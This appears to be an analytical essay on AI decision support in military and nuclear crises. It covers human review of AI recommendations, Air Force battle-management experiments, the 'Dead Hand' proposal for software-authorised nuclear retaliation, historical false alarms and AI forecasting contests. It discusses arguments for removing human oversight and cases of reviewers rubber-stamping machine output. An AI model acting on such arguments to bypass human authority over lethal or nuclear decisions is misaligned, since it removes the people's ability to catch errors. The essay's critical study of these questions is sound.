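Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between machine prediction and human judgement seems clear when a machine only gives a probability. But many decision-support systems also rank responses, which requires assigning values to the possible outcomes. Suppose a system predicts that reinforcing the border carries a 5 per cent chance of losing a disputed district and a 10 per cent chance of war, while a diplomatic protest carries a 40 per cent chance of losing the district and a 3 per cent chance of war. The protest ranks first if war is more than five times as bad as losing the district, and reinforcement ranks first if it is less than five times as bad. A minister who sees only the ranking has accepted someone else's judgement of how much worse war would be, perhaps without knowing it.

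Goldfarb and Lindsay can reply that a ranking applies human judgement that somebody specified earlier. They say the open question for any AI is who makes the judgements and when. The distinction between prediction and judgement is still useful for analysing the decision, but it does not show that the leader is the person judging. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", where a minister or commander is less likely to examine them.

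In NATO's targeting project, for example, the designers plan to feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into an automated system, while human judgement remains "the ultimate authority". Commanders would then exercise much of their judgement before a particular target appears. This could be an improvement, because a commander with a week to think about acceptable harm can do so more carefully than one with thirty seconds. It works badly when the situation differs from what the commander had in mind, or when the numbers leave out something that mattered. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that turning complex assessments into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choices.

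Armed forces have chosen the wrong measure of success even without AI. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that the United States measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors, and the total was a poor measure of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Predicting the body count more accurately would not have helped, because the mistake was in deciding what to value.

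### Models that argue about goals

Language models make the distinction between prediction and judgement harder to maintain. A minister can ask one whether the disputed district is worth a war, and it will discuss alliances, lives and precedent. Lindsay replies that generative AI still relies on statistical prediction, and Erskine and Miller make a similar point, but this does not establish how good the model's arguments are.

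The formal model is also dated on this point. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that no AI could infer what people value, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments. Language models are now trained on people's approval, which teaches them which answers people are likely to prefer. A language model given everything a president had said about an ally might estimate quite well how much risk of war the president would accept to defend it. To that extent, working out payoffs has become a prediction problem.

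A better reply is that predicting a preference is different from forming one. A president may have no settled view about an unprecedented trade-off until a crisis forces them to think about it, so there may be nothing yet to predict. Just as an accurate opinion poll does not elect anyone, even a perfect forecast of the president's choice would not give the machine the authority to make it.

I find this reply convincing, but it changes the argument.

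The argument for human judgement now rests on who has the right to decide, and no longer on the economic claim that people keep the job of judging because machines cannot do it. The right to decide may be a stronger reason to keep people in charge, but it does not support the prediction that armed forces will invest in human judgement because its market value has risen.

### Leaders who delegate anyway

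Even if judgement becomes more valuable, leaders may not supply more of it. Lindsay writes that military services and contractors have incentives to oversell AI and undervalue the human work it depends on. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, released in January 2026, required adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release but left guidance on how to use them for later. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official told the outlet that the pace of deployment might be the reason, and that commanders demand new targets faster once they have worked through their first lists. That pressure could lead to automation bias, where people accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. They would then have less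 influence when, according to the theory, they matter most.

Goldfarb and Lindsay can answer that their theory predicts where delegation will go wrong, not that leaders will avoid it. They warn that automated weapons could kill the wrong people or react to false alarms. Lindsay also expects organisations to bring people back once they are disappointed to find how much repair and supervision their systems need.

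A maintenance office can reasonably rely on disappointing results to show that it has delegated too much to machines, because it can order the wrong parts one month and change its procedures the next. An army in a long conventional war can also learn this way to some extent, although people die while it does. In a nuclear crisis, a government might discover that it had delegated too much only after the missiles had been launched.

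## The view that human review is the weak point

Other analysts worry instead that armed forces will delegate too little to machines. They argue that requiring a person to approve each step slows the response and can make the result worse. Most are writing about cyber defence or fast conventional combat, but a few extend the argument to nuclear retaliation.

### An opponent that does not wait

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" because it slows decisions. In its account, AI can cut the time needed to gather and interpret information almost to nothing, but while a person makes the decision, the whole process can move only as fast as that person. An adversary that lets machines complete the process could act orders of magnitude faster.

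The article starts with figures on cyber defence from the Zero Day Clock, a tracker kept by security researchers. It measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. AI tools have started to write fixes for the flaws they find, but they send each fix to a person for approval.

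These figures show how fast attackers have become, but not how much of a defender's delay comes from human review, since staff also have to test and install repairs. Even so, the case for automation is good here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automatic repair breaks a server once in fifty times, at a cost of $10,000, while waiting a day for approval carries a 5 per cent chance of a break-in costing $1 million. On average, even a perfect reviewer would save only $200 per repair, and the wait would cost $50,000. The balance changes when nobody can undo a mistake. If a wrong action could start a war, even a small chance of catching the error may justify a long wait, unless waiting risks something equally bad.

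The Cipher Brief article says it is "not a blanket case for autonomy". It argues that people should keep making most decisions in planning and intelligence analysis, which together cover much of strategic assessment, and it calls lethal force a harder case than cyber defence. It also argues that reviewers defeat much of the purpose of using a machine if they redo its work, and have little reason to be there if they don't. But checking work is often quicker than redoing it. An officer can verify that an aircraft has enough fuel for a mission without planning the mission again.

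The argument also depends on adversaries being willing to remove people from decisions. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. His claim is about tactical weapons, so it is weak evidence that any of these governments would let software decide whether to go to war.

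Some people who accept the argument about speed still want humans in the loop for the gravest decisions. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, writes that combat across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace moves too fast for unaided human thought. She would shift human authority as a conflict develops. People would be on the loop for fast machine actions but in the loop for decisions that commit the state or could cause escalation. They would also shape the system's aims and thresholds throughout.

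### Overloaded reviewers

Human review slows decisions, and in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay from about 2024, Hill and Gerras of the US Army War College argue that in high-intensity war it would often make them worse too. The title refers to a television comedy in which two workers cannot wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them. They hide the unwrapped ones in their clothes and mouths, and the supervisor, seeing a clear belt, orders it to go faster.

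Hill and Gerras are attacking a common piece of reasoning: people have abilities that machines lack, machines have abilities that people lack, and so the two together will outperform either alone. The conclusion does not follow if putting them together damages what each can do. Sensors and drones would produce more decisions than people could examine, and each delay would make the next recommendation more out of date. Under that pressure, the essay predicts, officers would improvise in three ways:

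- **Bundling decisions.** An officer might approve twenty strikes as one package. The officer would still be in the loop on paper, but the software would in effect have made the individual choices.
- **Deferring to the machine.** Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. He spent 20 seconds on each target and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".
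- **Altering the settings.** Without permission, an officer might lower a decision's priority, extend its deadline, ask for shorter summaries or let the software handle more cases alone. In a system whose parts depend closely on one another, a change that clears one backlog could disrupt actions elsewhere.

The Lavender testimony is evidence of deference, but the essay offers no comparable case of bundling or altered settings, so much of its argument is a forecast. Deference also does less damage than the other problems. A reviewer who approves everything adds delay and gives a false impression of human control but doesn't change the machine's choices. A reviewer makes those choices worse only by rejecting good recommendations or interfering with the system.

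Hill and Gerras suggest that human involvement might also make war less humane. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human if they believed an algorithm had selected them. An AI designed to limit risks to people might then make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI that only gives advice. Officers might view targets similarly, but job applicants are a distant comparison, and the suggestion depends on designers being able to build compassion into an AI.

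### What the Air Force measured

How much a reviewer can add depends on how good the machine's recommendations are. The US Air Force has published some figures from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week experiments, software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during operations.

DASH 2, held in July 2025, tested tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Officials measured the speed gain in different ways. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*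 (2025) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, as saying that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in plans per minute from those figures.

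Claude added that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Only about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said a single fix would have raised the figure above 90 per cent.

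The most striking results come from DASH 3, held in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that six industry teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators to generate courses of action, which are sequences of moves that achieve a commander's aim. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled ship. The software produced recommendations up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and 97 per cent of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

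Henley does not say who judged validity. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Joint Base San Antonio reports that members of the sponsoring team assessed the speed, correctness and completeness of the solutions in an earlier experiment. The call for proposals for the course-of-action experiment, reproduced by BidNet Direct, lists the same criteria, along with user experience. None of these accounts mentions an outside judge, so the Air Force evaluated tools that it wanted.

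The comparison favoured the software in other ways, some of which Ohlund pointed out to Breaking Defense. The Air Force deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the 97 per cent tool had reformatted the briefing data so that their software could use it. The headline also compares the best tool with people in general. The organisers added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them, so the result does little to show whether the tools would still make the kind of mistake Claude described.

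Above all, the 97 and 48 per cent figures compare plans written by software with plans written by people. To test Hill and Gerras's claim, the Air Force would need to compare the software alone with the same software checked by a busy reviewer. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good foundation. Her remark suggests that people had something to add, but it is one person's impression.

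Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many of the software's plans are valid. Suppose the reviewer stops half of the bad plans but also rejects a tenth of the good ones. If 70 of every 100 plans are valid, the reviewer stops 15 bad plans and loses 7 good ones. If 97 are valid, the same reviewer stops 1.5 bad plans and loses 9.7 good ones. A reviewer who was useful can therefore become a burden as the software improves, even if nobody panics or cheats.

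But the two errors may not be equally harmful. At 97 per cent validity, this reviewer is still worth having if approving a bad plan does more than about six and a half times as much harm as losing a good one. That condition might not hold for a supply flight, but it very likely holds for a strike that could start a war. The reviewer's error rates can also change. Nobody can examine 6,000 solutions an hour, but an officer might examine the five that would be hardest to reverse. Armed forces can redesign a bad review step instead of removing it, for example by sending people fewer cases and giving them longer on each.

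### Plans with checkable answers

Experts can largely check the answers to DASH's planning problems by working out whether an aircraft has enough fuel, whether a missile can reach its target and whether support will arrive in time. The operators and the software received the commander's intent in advance, along with figures for each weapon's chance of success. They had to work out how to achieve an aim that someone else had chosen.

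A strategic assessment has no such answer sheet, and later events may not show whether it was right. If a government moves an aircraft carrier and its rival does not attack, the carrier may have deterred the rival, or the rival may never have planned to attack. Evaluators could check the assessment's facts and judge its reasoning, but a score of 97 per cent would mean much less than it does on a test with known answers.

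The Air Force itself gives the tools a limited role. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. In May 2026 a larger experiment linked three functions: identifying what needed attention, matching capabilities to it and generating courses of action. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the purpose was to present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander".

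He has since said that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". Such problems would be closer to strategic assessment, but the Air Force would need a different way to mark the answers. Henley, who reports the remark in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no validity scores for the latest experiment.

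### A dead hand for the United States

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) extend the case for removing human review to nuclear weapons. They argue that new weapons are shortening the time a president would have to respond to an attack. They quote an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with even less warning. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose the response and direct the forces.

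They presented this as one option among several. The United States could also build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when it had warning, or put adversaries under the same time pressure to push them towards arms control. They acknowledged that AI "is no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go.

Their 2024 update, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, proposes that after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted a real attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

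Lowther and McGiffin make a good point about preparation. They say presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision without ever having practised it. Judging in advance could improve the choice, as with the rules that NATO plans to build into its targeting system. But manual mode or taking part in exercises would also provide that benefit. Automatic mode removes the president's last chance to ask whether the attack is real and whether the prepared response still makes sense. Finding the "closest" scenario could also require difficult judgement, for instance if a single missile might be an accident.

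As a safeguard, they would have several algorithms of different designs assess the data and would bring in a person if the algorithms disagreed. This works only if the algorithms make different mistakes. Algorithms that all used the same satellite images might all mistake the same reflection for a missile. Radar could provide an independent check, but it is likely to miss the stealthy missiles that worry Lowther and McGiffin, and software cannot assess an attack that no sensor has detected, however fast it runs.

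The argument from deterrence is that an enemy would have less reason to test the other side's nerve if it knew that nobody could hesitate to retaliate. This argument does not depend on better detection. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, explains it using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. Whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible is a question for experiments, but even a credible threat deters only deliberate attacks. Johnson points out that a false alarm, a cyberattack or planted data could also set off the machine, and that nobody could stop it once it was active.

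Perimeter is the usual precedent, but accounts of it conflict. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that the Soviet Union deployed it in the late 1980s for use only if leaders feared losing control of their forces. In their 2024 account, losing contact with the leadership triggers the launch of missiles that transmit launch codes to the remaining nuclear forces. They mention no human decision at that point, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz say a person still had to decide. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described the system as improved and working. Johnson notes that some media reports claim it now uses AI, but he does not confirm them.

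Perimeter also had a different purpose from the American proposal. It made retaliation possible even if the leaders were killed, so they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. An American system in automatic mode would respond to a warning that weapons were in flight, which could be a false alarm. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting for weapons to land could leave the United States without its leaders and much of its ability to send orders. A backup that passed authority to another person after a confirmed nuclear explosion would address part of that problem without letting software order the launch.

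## Can a system trained on the past assess a crisis without precedent?

Automatic retaliation would need software that can recognise a nuclear attack, although no sensor has ever recorded one. A system that only advises ministers while a rival mobilises has a similar problem, because it must assess a situation that differs from every earlier one, perhaps in the way that matters most. Hunter and Bowen think more data would never solve this. Goldfarb and Lindsay think the answer depends on the data available for each task, and they expect the data for strategy to be poor. Both pairs wrote before software could match skilled people at predicting political events.

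### Five hundred crises

The International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic database, lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. That is a small number to learn from, and the cases have little in common, ranging from border disputes in the 1920s to Cold War standoffs.

None of the 512 crises included a nuclear exchange. If an event has not happened in *n* similar and independent cases, its true chance per case could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 512 crises, that is about 0.6 per cent. But most of these crises could never have become nuclear. If, for illustration, only 50 could have, the upper limit would be about 6 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with both a serious danger and a negligible one, and software fitted to the same record cannot narrow the range without other information.

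Even the labels on past cases are uncertain. According to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 cases between 1918 and 1994 in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. Systems trained on the two governments' files might learn to classify the same case differently, one as an emergency and the other as routine.

Unlike truck engines, adversaries also change their behaviour. Gallitelli points out that an intelligence officer cannot use predictions drawn from past experience to tell when an enemy will do something unconventional. His examples are Germany's mobile offensives from 1939 and Ukraine's resistance in 2022. Both surprised human analysts too, so they are evidence against extrapolation in general as much as against machines.

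The last difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and the one it now faces. Messmer considers the gap between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. For example, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified US review, estimated that only 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol or in transit in the early 1980s. A system trained on data from those years would learn that most submarines stay in port. In a crisis, a frightened Soviet government would send more of them to sea to protect them, and a government planning an attack might do the same. The system could correctly report that the deployment was unusual, but it would have no past cases from which to learn whether the government was frightened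 or planning an attack.

### How much an alarm is worth

The rarity of attacks causes problems even for a very accurate sensor. An event's base rate is how often it happens, before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. In an example with illustrative numbers, a detector checks for an attack every hour, catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. Attacks come once in 1,000 years.

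A year has 8,760 hours, so the detector raises about one false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years, it would raise about 876 false alarms and probably one true alarm. Only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms would therefore indicate a real attack.

Working in odds gives the same result and makes it easier to add more evidence. In any given hour, the odds of an attack are 1 to 8.76 million. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as otherwise (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so it multiplies the odds by 9,900, to about 1 to 885. If a crisis makes an attack 100 times as likely, the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. A second sensor with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies the odds by 9,900 again. In calm times, two alarms would mean a real attack about 92 per cent of the time.

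| What the warning centre has | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm, calm times | 0.1% |
| One alarm, during the crisis | 10% |
| Two alarms, calm times, independent errors | 92% |
| Two alarms, calm times, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1% |
| Two alarms, calm times, all errors shared | 0.1% |

The fourth row matters most for anyone designing a warning system. If just one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, the figure drops from 92 per cent to about 1 per cent. The American cross-check between satellites and radar makes a shared cause less likely. But if engineers trained the software for both on the same simulated attacks, the two programs could make the same mistakes.

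The 10 per cent figure for the crisis depends heavily on a guess that the crisis makes an attack 100 times likelier. If it makes an attack only ten times likelier, an alarm means about a 1 per cent chance of attack, and if it makes one 1,000 times likelier, the chance is 53 per cent. Sensors cannot measure this multiplier, because it depends on what the adversary wants and fears. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, as forces exercise, test missiles and jam each other's equipment. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 10 per cent figure would fall to about 1 per cent.

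Learned systems could still help. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and other software that would detect sensor readings that suggest a fault. If such tools made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm in calm times would signal a real attack about 1 per cent of the time. Operators could measure that improvement within a few years of peacetime use, but not how many real attacks the software would miss.

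### The Soviet model of the balance of power

In the mid-1970s, the Soviet security service, the KGB, developed a computer program to assess the danger of nuclear war. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to the Advisory Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer evaluate the strategic balance without such a model because Western technology was advancing and relations with the United States had become too complicated.

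VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted elements, and about 200 people kept its data up to date. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100 for combined military, economic and political power, and rated the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, but preferred 70. By 1984 the program had put the country at 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board repeats a claim that a Soviet pre-emptive attack would have followed within weeks.

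The weights reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Industrial output and manpower mattered greatly in that war, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a government with thousands of nuclear warheads will use them. The designers had applied the lessons of one kind of war to another. VRYAN does not seem to have been trained on data, since the Board describes specialists building it from factors they had chosen, but a model trained on the same history could have the same flaw.

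A deeper problem was the KGB analysts' assumption that a United States with decisive superiority might attack. VRYAN measured superiority, so a worsening score looked like a growing danger, even though the score did not measure American leaders' intentions. Those leaders knew they were not planning a first strike. Many of the KGB's specialists on the United States apparently had serious reservations about some views of the agency's chief, Yuri Andropov, but they agreed that marked American superiority could lead to an attack.

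In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services also began watching for physical signs of an attack, in a programme usually called RYAN. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer trace it in *Forecasting Nuclear War* through the files of the East German security ministry, which worked on it with the KGB until 1989. A full war scare followed in 1983, as NATO prepared to deploy missiles that Soviet planners believed could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. That November, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

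It is unknown how much the computer contributed to this fear. The Board found no evidence that VRYAN was tied to military plans and called its influence on the Politburo unclear. It suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The fear had many other causes, including an American military build-up and harsh words on both sides. VRYAN is therefore a good example of a badly designed assessment, but it may not have brought leaders closer to war.

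Human analysts did badly too. In 1984 American intelligence twice told policymakers that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and treated their statements as propaganda. A later CIA study (1997) concluded that the Soviet fears were probably genuine. The Board blamed the habit of assuming that adversaries think as we do. Americans knew that their country would not start a war and assumed that Soviet leaders knew this too.

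The Board recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could reasonably have concluded that propaganda was the most likely explanation and still have advised caution, because ignoring a real fear would have been dangerous. A forecasting system could produce the probabilities, but someone would have to ask it for the unlikely explanations as well as the most likely one.

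The officers in charge of Able Archer chose correctly when they saw signs of the Soviet alert and left Western forces as they were. The Board credits "instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told the officers what the signs might mean. This is awkward evidence for human judgement, because they could not have given good reasons for a decision that may have mattered a great deal.

### False alarms in Colorado and Moscow

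While VRYAN was producing pessimistic assessments of a slow trend, American computers were reporting attacks that did not exist. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects declassified records of these false alarms. Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. A caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to telephone the president when he learned that the warning was false. UPI (2019) attributes the false warning to a launch drill that the warning system treated as real, while the National Security Archive attributes it to routine testing of an overworked computer. In both accounts, something meant for practice or testing had reached the live displays.

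The next false warnings came from worn-out computer chips. On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles, and the count jumped to 200. No other command centre's display showed any, but in less than two minutes Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. It happened again three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, describes almost identical data and records that some crews started their engines, although officers resolved the alarm without the high-level conference call that the first one had triggered.

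On 3 June, the officers knew that the other centres saw nothing, which the faulty display did not show, and that computers can fail. Software trained to spot faults might have caught this error sooner than they did, because a count that jumps to 200 on one screen and stays at zero on the others is an obvious anomaly. The 1979 alarm would have been harder to catch because engineers design practice attacks to look like real ones. A program that compared the tracks with known missile tracks might have classified them as real.

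A third type of error came from a correct detection. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible path of one seemed to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a threat conference and ended it five minutes later, when they could tell that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Agahi makes the general point that detecting a launch is different from judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context.

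Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to be ready for another false alert but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. Those safeguards had worked each time, but the alarms came when officers had no particular reason to expect an attack, and the worked example shows how much that matters. During a confrontation, the same display would have been more likely to indicate a real attack, and frightened officers might have overestimated that likelihood.

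The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came at a worse moment, in the middle of the war scare. In Messmer's account, a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He treated the warning as false and did not report an attack. His superiors later reprimanded him for not following protocol.

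Arithmetic supports Petrov's doubts. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, seeing five could cut the odds of an attack by up to a hundredfold. But a rule that works in one false alarm can fail in another. The same reasoning would have misled officers in Colorado in 1979, because a real first strike might look just like the 1,400 missiles reported there. Those officers needed to know the state of the computer and what other sensors showed.

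Some accounts overstate Petrov's role. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) states that only his doubt stopped the Soviet Union from launching. But the Advisory Board believed that no more than three political leaders could authorise nuclear weapons. If Petrov had reported an attack, those leaders would have had a few minutes to decide, and they might have doubted the warning too.

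A computer could in principle have used everything that Petrov and the American officers knew. A programmer could write a rule about small attacks, and a modern language model given the facts might suggest that a five-missile strike made little sense. But it is hard to give the system the right facts in advance, because nobody knows which ones will matter in the next crisis. Petrov and the officers could use whatever they happened to know, including that their own equipment was unreliable.

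### The forecasting tournaments

Language models draw on far more outside knowledge than VRYAN or a missile filter, and forecasting contests show how well they use it. On 5 September 2026, an AI finished ahead of hundreds of entrants to win the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. It was the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent fewer than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example closer to strategic assessment, the question of whether the United States would attack Iran.

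People in the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. In early 2026, Metaculus ran a stricter comparison between ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, on 99 questions. The bots averaged −1.25, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the people did better. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the 2026 comparison.

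ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. Epoch AI notes that it asks only about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so a model cannot have read the answers during training. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records. Some of the questions come from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), a database of political violence. The institute's scores combine these with questions on finance, economics and Wikipedia, so they do not show how well the systems forecast war.

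Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from a single round in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and updated little. It also doubts that the systems are forecasting independently. In an earlier test, a model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench results in August and found that none of the 527 forecasters reliably beat the market price they were given. That group included the superforecasters' median, so the finding also counts against human skill on these questions.

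The criticisms weaken the claim of parity on ForecastBench, but they do not account for the results of the contest against the professionals, whose forecasts Metaculus hid from the bots. AI systems have become good at forecasting public events a few months ahead, and governments have noticed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

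### From oil prices to nuclear crises

These systems forecast well because they draw on past cases, which is a reason to doubt them in a crisis without precedent. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues that their main advantage is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week. This helps a great deal with forecasting an election in Ethiopia, since there have been many elections, but it helps less when there are no relevant past cases.

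Starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may work badly when the process itself is changing, as it already has in forecasting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that progress. For example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026. Some experts reply that these errors are connected and amount to one large miss, which even good forecasters will sometimes have, but that would be little reassurance to a government whose large miss came in a nuclear crisis.

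We also learn almost nothing from tournaments about how well forecasters judge very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 possible attacks a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the attacks happens, and then the second gets a slightly better score. Yet a tenfold error in the base rate would change the chance that a warning is real about tenfold.

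Leaders in a crisis usually need conditional forecasts, such as what the rival will do if they move the bombers compared with what it will do if they don't. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts expected gradual improvement, but they thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters in late 2026. Crisis forecasts are also more exposed to deception, because a rival would have strong reasons to plant misleading evidence, while few people have a reason to deceive a bot about next month's oil price.

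None of this shows that people would do better. No living leader has managed a nuclear exchange, and the American analysts of 1984 had read far more about the Soviet Union than most presidents will. Language models can also solve some new problems. The forecaster at Preseen changed his mind about them partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof, while nobody can check most strategic assessments in the same way.

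### Tests that would narrow the dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute is working to provide some of the missing evidence. It planned a new round with human superforecasters for autumn 2026 and is building a better test of conditional forecasts. It is also using Freeciv, an open strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A game has fixed rules and no real deaths, so good results would show that a system can reason about causes in general, but not that it understands a particular government.

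A test closer to crises would cover events that happen often enough to score, such as whether a mobilisation will end on schedule, a border clash will spread, or a rival will answer an alert with its own. Experts, AI systems and experts using AI would all forecast the same cases before anyone knew the outcome. A team would plant some false evidence to mislead them. The organisers would publish missed escalations and false alarms separately, since a single average would hide both.

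Researchers could also measure distribution shift directly by fitting a system to crises up to a certain year and testing it on later ones, or by leaving out every crisis between nuclear powers and seeing how far its accuracy fell on those. This is harder with language models, because their training data includes how the old crises ended. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting studies, is skeptical of claims of superhuman skill based on past questions because information about the outcomes can leak into the test. A model trained only on text written before November 1983 would avoid the problem. Researchers could give it the reports that reached Washington that month and see whether it took Soviet fears seriously.

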